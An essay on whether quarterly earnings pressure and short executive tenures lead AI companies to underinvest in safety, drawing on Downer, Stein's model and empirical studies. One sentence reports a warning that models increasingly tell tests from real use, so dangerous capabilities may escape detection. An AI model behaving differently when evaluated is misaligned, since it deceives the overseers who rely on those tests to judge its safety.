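# Short-term corporate incentives, AI safety spending, and accountability after executives leave

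## The argument that short horizons weaken safety

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide how much to spend on preventing their systems from causing harm. The executives who make that decision usually hold their posts for a few years, but the harm may take longer to appear, or may never appear. This mismatch is the basis for two claims. The first is that pressure for immediate results and short executive tenures lead companies to spend too little on safety. The second is that when a failure does surface, the people whose decisions led to it have often left with their pay, and little can be done to hold them accountable.

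Sociologists who study accidents made both claims about nuclear plants, oil companies and aircraft makers before anyone made them about AI. The general tendency is called short-termism, which means giving up something worth more to the company in the long run to show better results now.

### What a company buys when it buys safety

Safety investment covers the money, staff, computing power and time before release that a company devotes to preventing harm from an AI system. Much of this goes on testing. Before a company releases a new model (the trained program behind a chatbot or an AI agent), its staff and sometimes outside specialists test whether the model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether users can get round its safeguards. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes such evaluations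 as an early warning system for catastrophe.

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as their makers intend. Some refine existing methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the company trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Others do exploratory research, such as working out what the inner parts of a network compute or how to get useful work from a system that nobody fully trusts. Exploratory research is harder to fund because, as Trout points out, the costs come up front and competitors can get many of the benefits for free.

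Companies also pay for security, which mainly means stopping thieves from copying the model, and for monitoring, in which staff watch for misuse and malfunction after release. The largest cost may be delay, which doesn't appear in any budget. A company that holds a model back for another month of tests loses a month of sales and gives its rivals a month to catch up.

Some of this spending pays for itself quickly. Customers dislike it when chatbots present invented facts as true, so a firm that fixed this fault would win business. Trout expects competition to produce plenty of safety work on frequent failures that customers notice, but not enough on rare catastrophes, which are unlikely in any one year and would cause very large losses. A disaster that has not happened has not driven customers away, and preventing one gives a company no dependable advantage over its rivals. The argument about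 short horizons concerns spending to prevent these catastrophes.

### Who decides

In an ordinary company, the chief executive sets the budget and has the final say on the release date, with advice from the heads of research, products and safety. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive, approves the broad financial plan and can dismiss the chief executive if it loses confidence. In a young company, investors often sit on the board themselves. Some AI companies have given a non-profit or a trust a say in choosing directors, which reduces investors' control.

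A safety team that asks for more computing power competes with product teams whose work will bring in revenue, and the person who chooses between them answers to investors who want a return. Those investors can see revenue, but they have much less information for judging whether the safety budget was large enough, because published accounts have no standard line for safety spending.

### The quarterly cycle

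Publicly traded companies in the United States have long reported their results every three months. A few weeks after a quarter ends, the company publishes its revenue, profit and earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares). Executives then take questions from analysts, most of whom work for banks and brokers and have already published forecasts of these figures. Investors have traded based on those forecasts, so the share price tends to react to the gap between forecast and result. A company's shares can fall the same day it reports a record profit because analysts had expected more.

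That gap affects executives' own pay. Annual bonuses commonly depend on revenue or profit targets, and chief executives of large American companies receive much of their pay in shares or options, whose value moves with the share price. Chief executives can also lose their jobs after several bad quarters in a row.

Safety spending appears in quarterly results almost entirely as a cost. American accounting rules require companies to deduct most research spending from profit in the period when they spend it, and preventing an accident adds no revenue. Delaying a release for safety testing also lowers short-term results. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $100 million a week, and the safety team asks to use the last three weeks of the quarter for more testing. Agreeing would take $300 million out of the quarterly revenue that analysts are waiting for. Those results would not show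 any harm the testing prevented, and later results might not either.

Private companies have no such calendar, but Trout's 2025 assessment of the industry describes a different pressure on them to increase revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private start-ups at the time. Start-ups like these were spending far more than they earned, and one that fails to increase revenue as promised can lose its backers and, soon after, its independence.

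### Downer's argument

John Downer, who teaches science and technology studies at the University of Bristol, linked these pressures to catastrophe in *Rational Accidents* (2024). The book covers reactors, deep-sea drilling platforms, deterrence systems and jetliners, and is mostly about what engineers can know. He discusses incentives because of a problem he had set out earlier.

Nobody can test a machine thoroughly enough to show that it will almost never fail. According to Downer's *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), regulators commonly want a critical part of an aircraft or a reactor to run for a billion hours, on average, between failures. A single test would have to run without a fault for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate that. Engineers instead build in spares and multiply the probabilities of failure. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance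 that both fail in that period is 1 in 100 million. But this calculation holds only if the two parts fail independently, and a single fault can disable both.

According to Downer, jetliner makers achieved this extraordinary reliability by investigating crashes and near misses for decades, correcting what they found, and otherwise changing the design as little as they could. These practices are expensive, and keeping designs stable means turning down new materials and technologies that promise a commercial advantage. Regulators cannot simply order them, either. In his essay *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer gives the example of a rule that demands more scrutiny for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one. Someone still has to judge which category a design belongs in. The final gains in safety therefore depend on senior managers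 who will choose an expensive practice over a nearer reward, and who can defend the choice without numbers that prove them right.

It matters, then, what those managers stand to gain or lose. In a passage that Trout quotes, Downer writes that organisations and the people in them work to time frames that suit such risks badly, which makes it "difficult to create accountability structures that prioritize the prevention of very rare accidents". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

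1. Managers hold a post for only a few years.
2. Companies answer to investors every quarter.
3. A rare catastrophe will probably not fall within any one manager's term.
4. Those who decide on prevention therefore gain little by it, while its cost counts against them at once.
5. Accountability for preventing such catastrophes is therefore hard to build.

Downer explicitly states his points about tenure and quarterly reports, as well as his conclusion. He only implies the steps between them, in the words "very rare", and the argument depends mostly on those steps.

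A disaster can be likely across an industry but unlikely during any one executive's tenure, as nuclear reactors show. Downer cites one estimate that serious meltdowns have occurred about once in every 3,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and another that puts the rate between one in 1,300 and one in 3,600. An executive who runs ten reactors for five years oversees 50 reactor-years. If the yearly chance of a meltdown at each reactor is *p*, the chance of at least one in that time is 1 − (1 − *p*)^50, which is about 1.7% at a rate of one in 3,000 and about 3.8% at one in 1,300. Nearly all such executives will leave without a meltdown, including most of those who cut corners. The world had roughly 400 working reactors before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and at one meltdown per 3,000 reactor-years, a fleet of that size would suffer one every seven or eight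 years on average.

Delay makes the mismatch worse, because safety cuts often cause latent harm, meaning harm whose cause is in place but which nobody has yet seen. Downer wrote his essay after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, apparently because somebody had left out the bolts. He read the failure as a sign that Boeing was becoming less willing or able to make costly choices for reliability. Each such choice makes only a tiny difference, so the effects of bad choices accumulate slowly. An executive who cuts back inspections may enjoy better results for the rest of the term and leave a successor to deal with the accident.

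A hypothetical example shows how this affects the person deciding. A safety programme costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%. An accident would cost the company $20 billion, so the programme saves an average of $100 million a year, twice what it costs. For a manager who stays five years, the programme lowers reported profit each year and reduces the chance of an accident during that time from about 4.9% to about 2.5%. In about 97 or 98 of 100 such terms, the manager would notice no effect of the programme other than its cost.

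*Risky Rewards* applies the same reasoning to the oil company BP. BP's failure to spend more on controlling major hazards looks irrational in hindsight, given what the accidents cost it. But it can look rational to a manager whose superiors judge each year's profit and loss, because underspending can go on for years without a disaster. Such a manager is concerned with the executive horizon, the period over which an executive's own pay, job and reputation depend on a decision's results, and the company's horizon can be much longer.

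Managers are accountable when they must explain their decisions to someone who can judge those decisions and impose consequences. A board can judge a sales director by sales, but counting catastrophes usually won't distinguish a careful manager from a careless one, because neither will have had any. The board would have to examine the precautions themselves, and in Downer's account decisions about precautions are exactly the ones that managers cannot justify by calculation.

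### What is fact and what is reasoning

The premises about tenure and investors are empirical, since researchers can count how long executives stay and study whether quarterly results change what they spend. The claim about a catastrophe falling within one term is partly empirical and partly arithmetic. Researchers could calculate the probability from the accident rate and the length of the term, but the rate has to come from experience, and AI has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate it.

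The claim that decision-makers gain little is an inference. It assumes that executives respond mainly to what happens to their own pay and position while they are in the job, and how far they do is also an empirical question. The step to accountability is the most conceptual of the five. It depends on what someone needs to know to hold an executive to account, and on how an uneventful term reveals very little. Even so, Downer describes accountability as "difficult", and how difficult it is will depend on the company and the rules around it.

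How soon a safety fault harms a company can vary widely, even within aviation. Aircraft makers accept delays and forgo attractive innovations, Downer notes, because they know that even a reputation for unreliability can be commercially disastrous. Frequent flying also exposes faults sooner. By his figures, the Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights in the 27 years in which Concorde, the supersonic airliner, made about 50,000. A fault that causes one crash in every million flights would bring down eight or nine 737s a year, well within any executive's term. At Concorde's rate of flying, the same fault would take more than 500 years, on average, to cause a crash.

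### From reactors to AI

Trout applied this argument to AI in December 2025. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research. He examines whether insurers can make AI developers more careful, and argues that premiums make developers pay now for distant losses. His benchmark is the level of care at which spending one more dollar on precautions would save society exactly one dollar of harm. He notes that a large body of sociological research finds that managers resist safety spending when it conflicts with profit. That alone does not show that they spend too little, since some precautions cost more than they save, but Downer's argument gives him a reason to think that they spend too little on preventing very rare accidents.

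When he turns to AI companies, though, he makes the point in one sentence of a footnote, where he writes that managers' incentives are probably misaligned there too, towards short-term revenue growth and away from long-term safety. He puts far more weight on the race for market share, research that rivals can copy, the reputation that all AI firms share, and the overconfidence of founders. Each of those could hold down safety spending even at a company whose chief executive planned to stay for thirty years. Downer's premises also describe established corporations with salaried managers and quarterly reports, whereas several of the firms Trout applied them to were start-ups, some still run by their founders.

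## Short-termism and three things mistaken for it

A company may spend little on safety because it is short-termist, but also because it is racing for market share, is overconfident about the risk, or knows that strangers will bear most of the harm. Each cause needs a different remedy. Paying a chief executive in shares that can't be sold for ten years might make them less short-termist. It would not change the mind of an executive who sincerely believes the model is safe, and it could encourage one who thinks the shares will be worth most if the company wins the race.

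### A definition and four tests

A company is short-termist only if what it gives up is worth more to it than what it gains now, after allowing for money next year being worth less than money today. If shareholders require a return of 10% a year, $100 now is worth the same as $110 next year, and a company that swaps one for the other loses nothing. A company that gives up $130 next year to get $100 now, because this year's figures will look better, is short-termist.

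The definition therefore requires that the company itself take a loss for the sake of appearances. The test is whether an imaginary owner would make the same choice if they held every share permanently, knew everything the manager knows, and cared only about the company's lifetime earnings.

An externality is a cost of a company's activity that falls on people outside it. The test is whether an owner who bore all the harm would make the same choice. Competitive racing means taking a risk because rivals will win the business if the company waits, and the test is whether a company without rivals would take the same risk. Honest underestimation means the decision-makers believe the danger is smaller than it is, and the test is whether someone who knew the true risk would make the same choice.

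Each test changes one circumstance and keeps the others the same. If the decision changes, that circumstance was one of its causes. Four invented decisions show how this works.

A company cuts a month of testing so that it can book $80 million of revenue before the quarter ends. Its customers would have waited, so the delay would have cost only $5 million in the long run, and the testing would have saved an expected $20 million in refunds and lost contracts. An owner who never sells would do the testing, for an expected gain of $15 million. The manager already knows the risk, so more information would not change the decision. The manager would also cut the testing if the company had no rivals or had to pay for harm to outsiders, because they would still want the revenue this quarter and any bill would come after the quarter had closed.

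Another company refuses to spend $30 million on a safeguard against criminals who might use its model to attack hospitals. The safeguard would prevent $200 million in expected harm to hospitals and patients but save the company only $10 million in expected lawsuits. An owner who never sells would refuse too, while an owner who bore all the harm would pay for the safeguard.

A third company releases its model early because a rival has just released one. Waiting a month to test the model would cost the company $150 million, since customers who sign with the rival will stay there for years. Testing would save the company $60 million in expected losses and everyone else $20 million. Even an owner who bore all $80 million of those expected losses would release the model early. Without the rival, waiting would cost $5 million and the company would test.

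The last company skips a $10 million test. Its engineers put the chance of a fault that would cost the company $5 billion at 1 in 100,000, which makes the expected loss $50,000. The true chance is 1 in 100, so the expected loss is actually $50 million. A patient owner with the same beliefs would also skip the test.

| Decision | Owner never sells | Owner bears all harm | No rivals | True risk known |
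|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut testing to book revenue this quarter | Tests | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice |
| Refuse the safeguard for hospitals | Same choice | Pays for it | Same choice | Same choice |
| Release early because a rival has | Same choice | Same choice | Tests | Same choice |
| Skip the test for an unlikely fault | Same choice | Same choice | Same choice | Tests |

Real decisions usually have more than one cause. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model when the quarter is about to end and a rival has just released one. An owner who never sells would still release because of the rival, and a company without rivals would still release because its manager wants the revenue this quarter. Each test on its own seems to rule out the cause it checks for, since the decision changes only if both pressures are removed. Applying the tests in pairs as well would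 catch these cases.

A start-up that will run out of money unless it releases next month is also hard to classify. An owner who never sells might well release too, since a bankrupt company has no future profits to sacrifice, even though the decision may look impatient. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from poor profits take too little care, while firms that mainly fear bankruptcy from accident claims can take more care than society needs. He suspects that many AI start-ups fear falling behind their competitors more than being sued.

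The test for honest underestimation is the hardest to apply, because often nobody knows the true risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. Competition may also select for this mistake. Trout argues that the company willing to build the most powerful systems fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An outsider could then easily blame racing for what was partly an honest error.

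In one survey of machine-learning researchers that Trout cites, 70% said safety research should get more or much more priority. He reads this as a sign of underinvestment across the field. It may be, but it doesn't identify which of the four causes is responsible, since respondents could give the same answer under any of them.

### Stein's model: why managers borrow from next year

Economists had an argument against the idea that the stock market makes managers short-sighted. If managers can't systematically fool investors, cutting a good investment to raise this year's profit will only lower the share price, so a manager who cares about the share price will invest for the long run. Investors don't need to be patient either. According to *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons*, traders can gain from a long-term investment without holding their shares until it pays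 off.

The economist Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) that managers may sacrifice the future even when investors are rational. His model starts with "natural earnings", the amount the company would earn if its manager did nothing to inflate the figures. Natural earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors use each year's earnings to estimate the lasting part.

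The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by an amount *b*, which lowers next year's earnings by *c*(*b*). Stein describes this as borrowing from next year. Reported earnings are therefore:

reported earnings = natural earnings + *b* (this year's borrowing) − *c*(*b*) (the cost of last year's borrowing)

The first dollar of borrowing costs 1 + *r* dollars next year, where *r* is the return that shareholders require. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager has to give up better and better projects to raise it, so the company is worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

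In the model, the manager sells a fraction π of their shares each year at the market price and keeps the rest. Stein also interprets π as the chance that a takeover forces the manager to sell, the company's need to raise money by issuing shares, or pay that depends on the share price.

When reported earnings rise by a dollar, investors raise their earnings forecast for every future year by α dollars. α is between 0 and 1, and is higher when current earnings are a better guide to future ones. At a discount rate of *r*, an extra α dollars every year forever is worth α/*r* today, so the company's market value rises by α/*r*.

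One more dollar of borrowing thus brings the manager a dollar of earnings now, plus πα/*r* from selling some shares at a higher price. It costs the manager next year's loss, but only on the shares they still hold. The manager stops borrowing when gain and cost are equal, which happens when:

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/*r*]

Here *c*′(*b*) is next year's cost of the last dollar borrowed. If the manager never sells, π is zero, the right-hand side falls to 1 + *r*, and the manager borrows nothing. The manager is willing to sacrifice more as π or α rises.

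Suppose shareholders require 10%, the manager sells a fifth of their shares each year, and α is 0.1. The formula gives (1.1 / 0.8) × 1.2 = 1.65. The manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar costs $1.65 next year, although shareholders who never sold would want to stop at $1.10. Suppose also that the manager reaches this point after borrowing $10 million, and that the whole $10 million costs $13.75 million the year after.[^]

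Once this becomes routine, the company gains $10 million each year by borrowing from the next year's earnings and loses $13.75 million because it did the same the year before. It therefore reports $3.75 million less than its natural earnings every year. Investors know that managers do this, so they add $3.75 million back when they estimate natural earnings and are right on average, but the company still loses that amount each year.

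### Why the manager can't simply stop

Suppose one manager stops borrowing, and assume for simplicity that this manager owns the whole company at the start of the year. Reported earnings fall by $10 million. Investors cannot see why, so they add back the usual $3.75 million and conclude that natural earnings have fallen by $10 million. They lower their forecast for every future year by $1 million, and the company's market value drops by $10 million.

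The manager loses $10 million of this year's earnings and another $2 million on the fifth of the shares they sell. Next year the company avoids the $13.75 million cost, which is worth $12.5 million today, but the manager has kept only four-fifths of the shares and so gets $10 million of that saving. Stopping therefore leaves the manager $2 million worse off. An owner who never sells would lose the same $10 million this year but get the full $12.5 million, and so be $2.5 million better off.

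Everyone would do better if managers stopped borrowing and investors believed them. But once investors believed them, any manager who secretly borrowed $10 million would gain $2 million. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking a bargain that would have helped both.

The trap depends on investors not seeing what a company cuts. They can see a new factory, so cancelling one is a poor way to impress them. Stein's examples of hidden investment include extra customer service, which accounts mix with ordinary running costs, and low prices that a company charges to win market share. He doesn't discuss safety, but testing seems to fit his description well, because outsiders rarely know how much testing a company planned or cut.

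Secrecy also makes the theory hard to test. Stein points out that ordinary accounting data cannot rule out many kinds of short-termism, because managers are least likely to sacrifice the investments that show up most clearly in the accounts. Share prices can mislead too. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found in 1985 that, outside the oil industry, share prices rose when companies announced more investment. Stein disagreed with some economists who took this as evidence that managers had no reason to cut investment. If managers accept only projects that return 65% when shareholders would be happy with 10%, any project they announce will be excellent news, and investors will never hear of the merely good ones they turned down.

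Other economists, notably Michael Jensen, thought that pressure from the stock market was healthy because it stopped managers from wasting shareholders' money. Stein partly agreed. Some safety programmes are wasteful, and an owner who never sells would cut those too. But Stein objected that investors who can't see inside a company can't make sure that managers cut only the waste.

The model's implications for AI start-ups are less clear. Investors can learn little from the current earnings of a company whose main product doesn't exist yet, so α is low and the company has less reason to inflate those earnings. A money manager told Stein that analysts of high-tech start-ups joked, "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." But a start-up that must keep selling new shares to survive has a high π, and if its investors judge it by revenue growth instead of profit, it has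 the same reason to inflate revenue. I expect the pressure to depend on which figure investors watch and how soon the company needs their money.

*The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) suggests that managers may cut investment to inform investors. In its model, managers know whether a fall in their company's value will last, but investors don't. Managers whose trouble is temporary cut investment to raise earnings and show that the company is sound, while the strongest companies don't need to. Unlike in Stein's model, investors learn something true from the cut. The cut would still count as short-termism under the test, since an owner who never sells has no reason to sacrifice investment to impress other investors.

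### A patient company can still spend too little

A company that has escaped Stein's trap, and whose owner will never sell, will still spend on safety only until another dollar saves it less than a dollar. It may stop long before society would want it to. Suppose each step in safety costs $10 million, and successive steps prevent $100 million, $50 million, $25 million, $12 million and $6 million of expected harm. A company that bore all of the harm would buy four steps. If it bears only 30%, the first three steps save it $30 million, $15 million and $7.5 million, so it will buy only two.

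Bankruptcy can widen this gap. A company worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of damage can pay for only a tenth of it, so its owners have little financial reason to worry about the rest. Trout examined this possibility using company finances from mid-2025 and a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought a liability that large could bankrupt several AI start-ups but was very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. To his surprise, he concluded that other causes of underinvestment probably matter more.

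Governments can make companies bear more of the harm they cause by imposing fines or requiring precautions. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, but that most risk management was still voluntary. A few jurisdictions had begun to make some of these practices legal requirements.

Underinvestment can also arise from ordinary dealings between an AI company and its customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about bookings. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency's reputation suffers or it pays a fine. Every company in the model maximises profit. The model includes no quarterly results and no managers whose interests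 differ from the owners', so impatience can't explain any underinvestment that results.

The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety. Each agency then bargains with the supplier over its fee, decides how much extra safety training to pay for, and competes for customers. More safety training reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns. An agency's cost per unit sold is *a* + *d*/*N*^β, where *N* is the effective amount of safety data behind its model. Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *d* scales the extra cost from imperfect training, and β sets how quickly that extra cost falls as *N* grows.

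Tsoy finds that the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. With five agencies, moderately similar services (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, the formulas imply that agencies aim for about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit. That is still about 3% less than the level that would be best if consumers' gains from the market were also counted. Ten agencies would exceed that level.

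The supplier may instead invest too little in safety, because its work helps every agency but it has to bargain for a share of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, and its training carries over to the agencies' work with diminishing returns (an exponent of 0.5). If the agencies also train the model themselves, the supplier invests only about a quarter of what would maximise industry profit. The agencies then make up the difference, so the chatbots end up just as safe but at a higher total cost. All the agencies would gain if they paid the supplier to do more, but separate negotiations don't produce that payment.

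This matters for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because they often sell AI models to other businesses, as the supplier in Tsoy's model does. But Tsoy's model has only one supplier, so it doesn't cover races between AI companies. It also assumes that the agencies are alike and that access to AI does not let one of them drive out the rest. Most importantly, it leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can reduce. The main analysis also excludes the harm that accidents do to consumers from its measure of their gains. The model is good evidence that patience alone doesn't guarantee the right amount of safety spending, but it can't be used to estimate how large the shortfall is for a rare catastrophe.

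### Don't customers already reward safety?

An AI company might reply that it has strong reason to be careful, because customers will leave if its products are dangerous. This argument has considerable merit. In the simplest economic models that Trout reviews, customers who understand a product's risks pay less for a dangerous one, so the maker pays for expected harm through a lower price. Some legal scholars argue that this pressure can partly or wholly replace the threat of lawsuits. Tsoy's travel agencies invest in safety for much the same reason. Bengio and colleagues note that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption, which would hurt the companies selling it.

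The reply works best when the people harmed are customers who can judge the risk in advance. Trout thinks people can compare the everyday reliability of chatbots fairly easily, partly because researchers publish how often different models make things up. Businesses find it much harder to foresee the effects of using an AI system throughout their operations. A hospital that criminals attack with the help of a model may never have bought anything from the company that made the model, so it can't take its business elsewhere.

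Reputation can also fail to deter carelessness because the public may blame a whole industry for one company's accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, public and regulatory hostility hurt the entire American nuclear industry. The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Trout writes that other nuclear operators pressed them to settle to avoid further public backlash. If an AI accident had the same effect, the careless company would keep all the money it saved on safety, while its rivals would share the reputational damage.

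Even when reputational damage falls on the right company, it usually comes late. Suppose cutting a month of testing brings in revenue now but drives customers away two years later. An owner who never sells will count those lost customers in full, but a manager who needs a good quarter may not.

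## Evidence that quarterly pressure cuts safety spending

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so researchers can't directly compare that spending with the timing of earnings reports. Economists have instead asked finance executives what they would sacrifice to hit an earnings target, and have studied injuries and research budgets at companies that barely hit one. These studies suggest that some managers cut spending that matters in the long term. There is much weaker evidence that less frequent reporting would stop them.

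### What finance executives admit

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 in depth. Most said they would avoid starting a project worth more than it cost if it meant falling short of analysts' consensus forecast for the current quarter, which is short-termism in the strict sense. 78% also admitted sacrificing long-term value to keep earnings smooth, although most of them meant only a small sacrifice.

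Executives said they would rather take "real economic actions" to reach their targets than adjust the accounts, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, an announcement from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The researchers had expected the opposite. A company that is $5 million short can sometimes make up the difference by lowering its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, which changes nothing in the business itself. But about 80% of the executives would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. The survey did not cover safety spending directly, and maintenance was the closest category.

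The survey's timing may have influenced the answers. It went out in late 2003, a year after Congress responded to the frauds at Enron and WorldCom with tougher penalties for false accounts, so executives had good reason to say they would not manipulate their accounts.

The survey's main weakness is that it measured what people said. Nobody checked whether the same executives had cancelled a project or put off repairs, or how often they came close enough to missing a forecast to be tempted. A later survey gives some idea of how willingness and practice might differ. In *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), 169 finance chiefs of public companies estimated that about 20% of firms manage their earnings to mislead investors in a given period. The two figures measure different things, since cutting maintenance to meet a forecast need not involve deception. Still, the 78% is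 not the share of companies that damage themselves every quarter.

### Injuries at companies that just meet forecasts

In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) compared worker safety at companies that met or just beat analysts' forecasts with safety at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. They explain in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that they chose the first group because earlier research had found such companies were more likely to have managed their earnings.

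The injury data came from records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, collected from individual factories, stores and other sites. These records cover injuries and illnesses serious enough to need time off work or professional medical treatment. *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports a sample of 35,350 establishment-years (one site observed for one year) from 868 companies. The sample left out financial firms and regulated industries.

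After allowing for other differences, the researchers found injury and illness rates 5% to 15% higher when a company met or just beat its forecast. The trade publication OHS Insider reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at these companies from 2002 to 2011, compared with one in 27 at the others. For a company with 10,000 workers, that would mean about 417 injuries instead of 370.

Caskey and Ozel found two likely causes. Workloads rose at the companies that just met their forecasts, and discretionary spending, which includes safety training, fell by more than the companies' circumstances would explain. The link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was stronger where fewer workers were unionized, and where a company's insurance premiums for injured workers depended less on the number of claims. Managers seem to have been more careful when injuries quickly cost the company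 money.

A surge in orders could produce some of the same pattern. Longer shifts would injure more people and also raise profits enough to meet the forecast, without any manager neglecting safety. But if surges in orders were the whole explanation, companies that comfortably beat their forecasts should have had at least as many injuries, and they had fewer.

The study's main weakness is that it measures pressure only indirectly, by where earnings landed relative to forecasts. A company that met its forecast by luck counts the same as one that cancelled safety training to meet it, and something else about the companies that just met their forecasts could still explain the difference. Employers also keep their own injury records, so if managers under pressure leave out some injuries, the real effect could be larger than the study found.

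Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers of these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on their calls with analysts. This doesn't necessarily contradict Caskey and Ozel, because analyst coverage may encourage companies to look after their workers in most years, while managers may still cut corners in a year when a forecast is just within reach. If so, removing analysts would remove both the pressure to cut corners and the scrutiny that encourages safety.

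### Research budgets around the target

Like exploratory safety work, research has upfront costs and uncertain benefits. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) compares American companies that just met analysts' earnings forecasts with companies that just missed them. When analysts expect earnings of $1.00 a share, a company that reports $1.00 is probably about as healthy as one that reports $0.99. If companies that just meet forecasts also tend to have slower growth in research spending, some of them probably cut research to meet those forecasts.

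Terry found this pattern, and also found that companies that just met forecasts produced less innovation afterwards. Equitable Growth's *The potential costs of "short-termism" to U.S. economic growth*, which describes an earlier version of the study, puts the difference at 2.5% slower growth in research and development. The effect eventually faded. Chief executives had a personal reason to prefer the cut, because their total pay was about 7% lower when the company missed its forecast.

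The comparison can't show whether companies cut research deliberately to meet their forecasts, because research costs come straight out of profit. A company whose project happened to finish early would spend less on research and be more likely to meet its forecast, even if nobody had been thinking about the forecast. Terry's finding that executives lose pay when they narrowly miss a forecast makes deliberate cuts more plausible, but it can't show how many of the cuts were deliberate.

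Terry then built a model of the whole economy to estimate the effects of this pressure. In the model, the pressure raises the average company's value by about 1%, because it restrains managers whose interests differ from shareholders'. But society loses when companies cut research, because other companies could have built on that research without paying for it. Terry estimates that the pressure slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The costs of short-termism?* (2023). These figures depend heavily on the model. In a 2017 draft, Terry estimated the loss of growth at 0.1% a year.

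If the model is right, even an owner who never sells would want to keep the quarterly pressure, because it makes the company more valuable on balance and most of the harm falls on people outside the company. If the same is true of safety research, giving executives a longer horizon might do little to restore spending on it.

### Does reporting less often help?

If quarterly reporting causes earnings pressure, companies should invest more when they report less often. Governments have changed how often companies must report several times, so researchers can test this in something close to an experiment. The two best-known studies reached different conclusions.

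Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam (2018) studied American companies between 1950 and 1970. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, required companies to report half-yearly from 1955 and quarterly from 1970. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam compared how investment changed at companies that had to start reporting more often and at companies that already did. If investment would otherwise have changed in the same way in both groups, any difference between them is the effect of the rule. Investment in fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, fell at the companies that had to report more often.

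Suhas Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal (2021) made the same kind of comparison in the United Kingdom, which stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research organisation that opposes less frequent reporting in the United States, reviewed both studies in a letter to the SEC. It reports that British companies that stopped issuing quarterly reports showed no statistically significant rise in capital spending, research or other long-term investment.

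The British study can't rule out a modest benefit. Companies chose whether to stop issuing quarterly reports, and those that stopped may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their investment. Fewer than 10% stopped, according to Jones Day's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026). If each of them had raised investment by 5%, average investment across the market would have risen by only about 0.5%. With so few companies, it is also hard to distinguish a real effect of that size from ordinary variation.

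The rules also differed. The American reforms gave investors profit figures they might not otherwise have seen until the end of the year. British companies could meet their quarterly requirement by describing recent trading in words, without giving profits, so their managers had less reason to cut spending before a report. By 2014 investors also had many more sources of information than in 1955, so the loss of one report changed less.

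Lower investment is also ambiguous, because it could mean managers had stopped wasting money. The Committee favours this reading of the American result and writes that Kraft and his colleagues attribute the decline to closer monitoring by the market. I find that hard to reconcile with their paper, titled *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*. And the Committee's footnote for the claim cites a different study, by Stephen Hillegeist and colleagues. But the Committee is right that a fall in investment doesn't by itself prove that a company has harmed its future.

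Other research is just as divided. Renhui Fu, Arthur Kraft and Huai Zhang (2020) found that companies that reported more often produced fewer and weaker patents. Jürgen Ernstberger and colleagues (2017) found that managers in the European Union made more decisions aimed at hitting earnings targets once they had to report quarterly, although, according to the Committee, the researchers did not show that these decisions damaged long-term value. Hillegeist and colleagues (2026) found that more frequent reporting made share prices a better guide for managers' investment decisions, and that profitability stayed higher for up to five years. Frequent reports may therefore improve some investment decisions and distort others. Which effect is larger would depend on how much investors already know and how easily managers can hide a spending cut.

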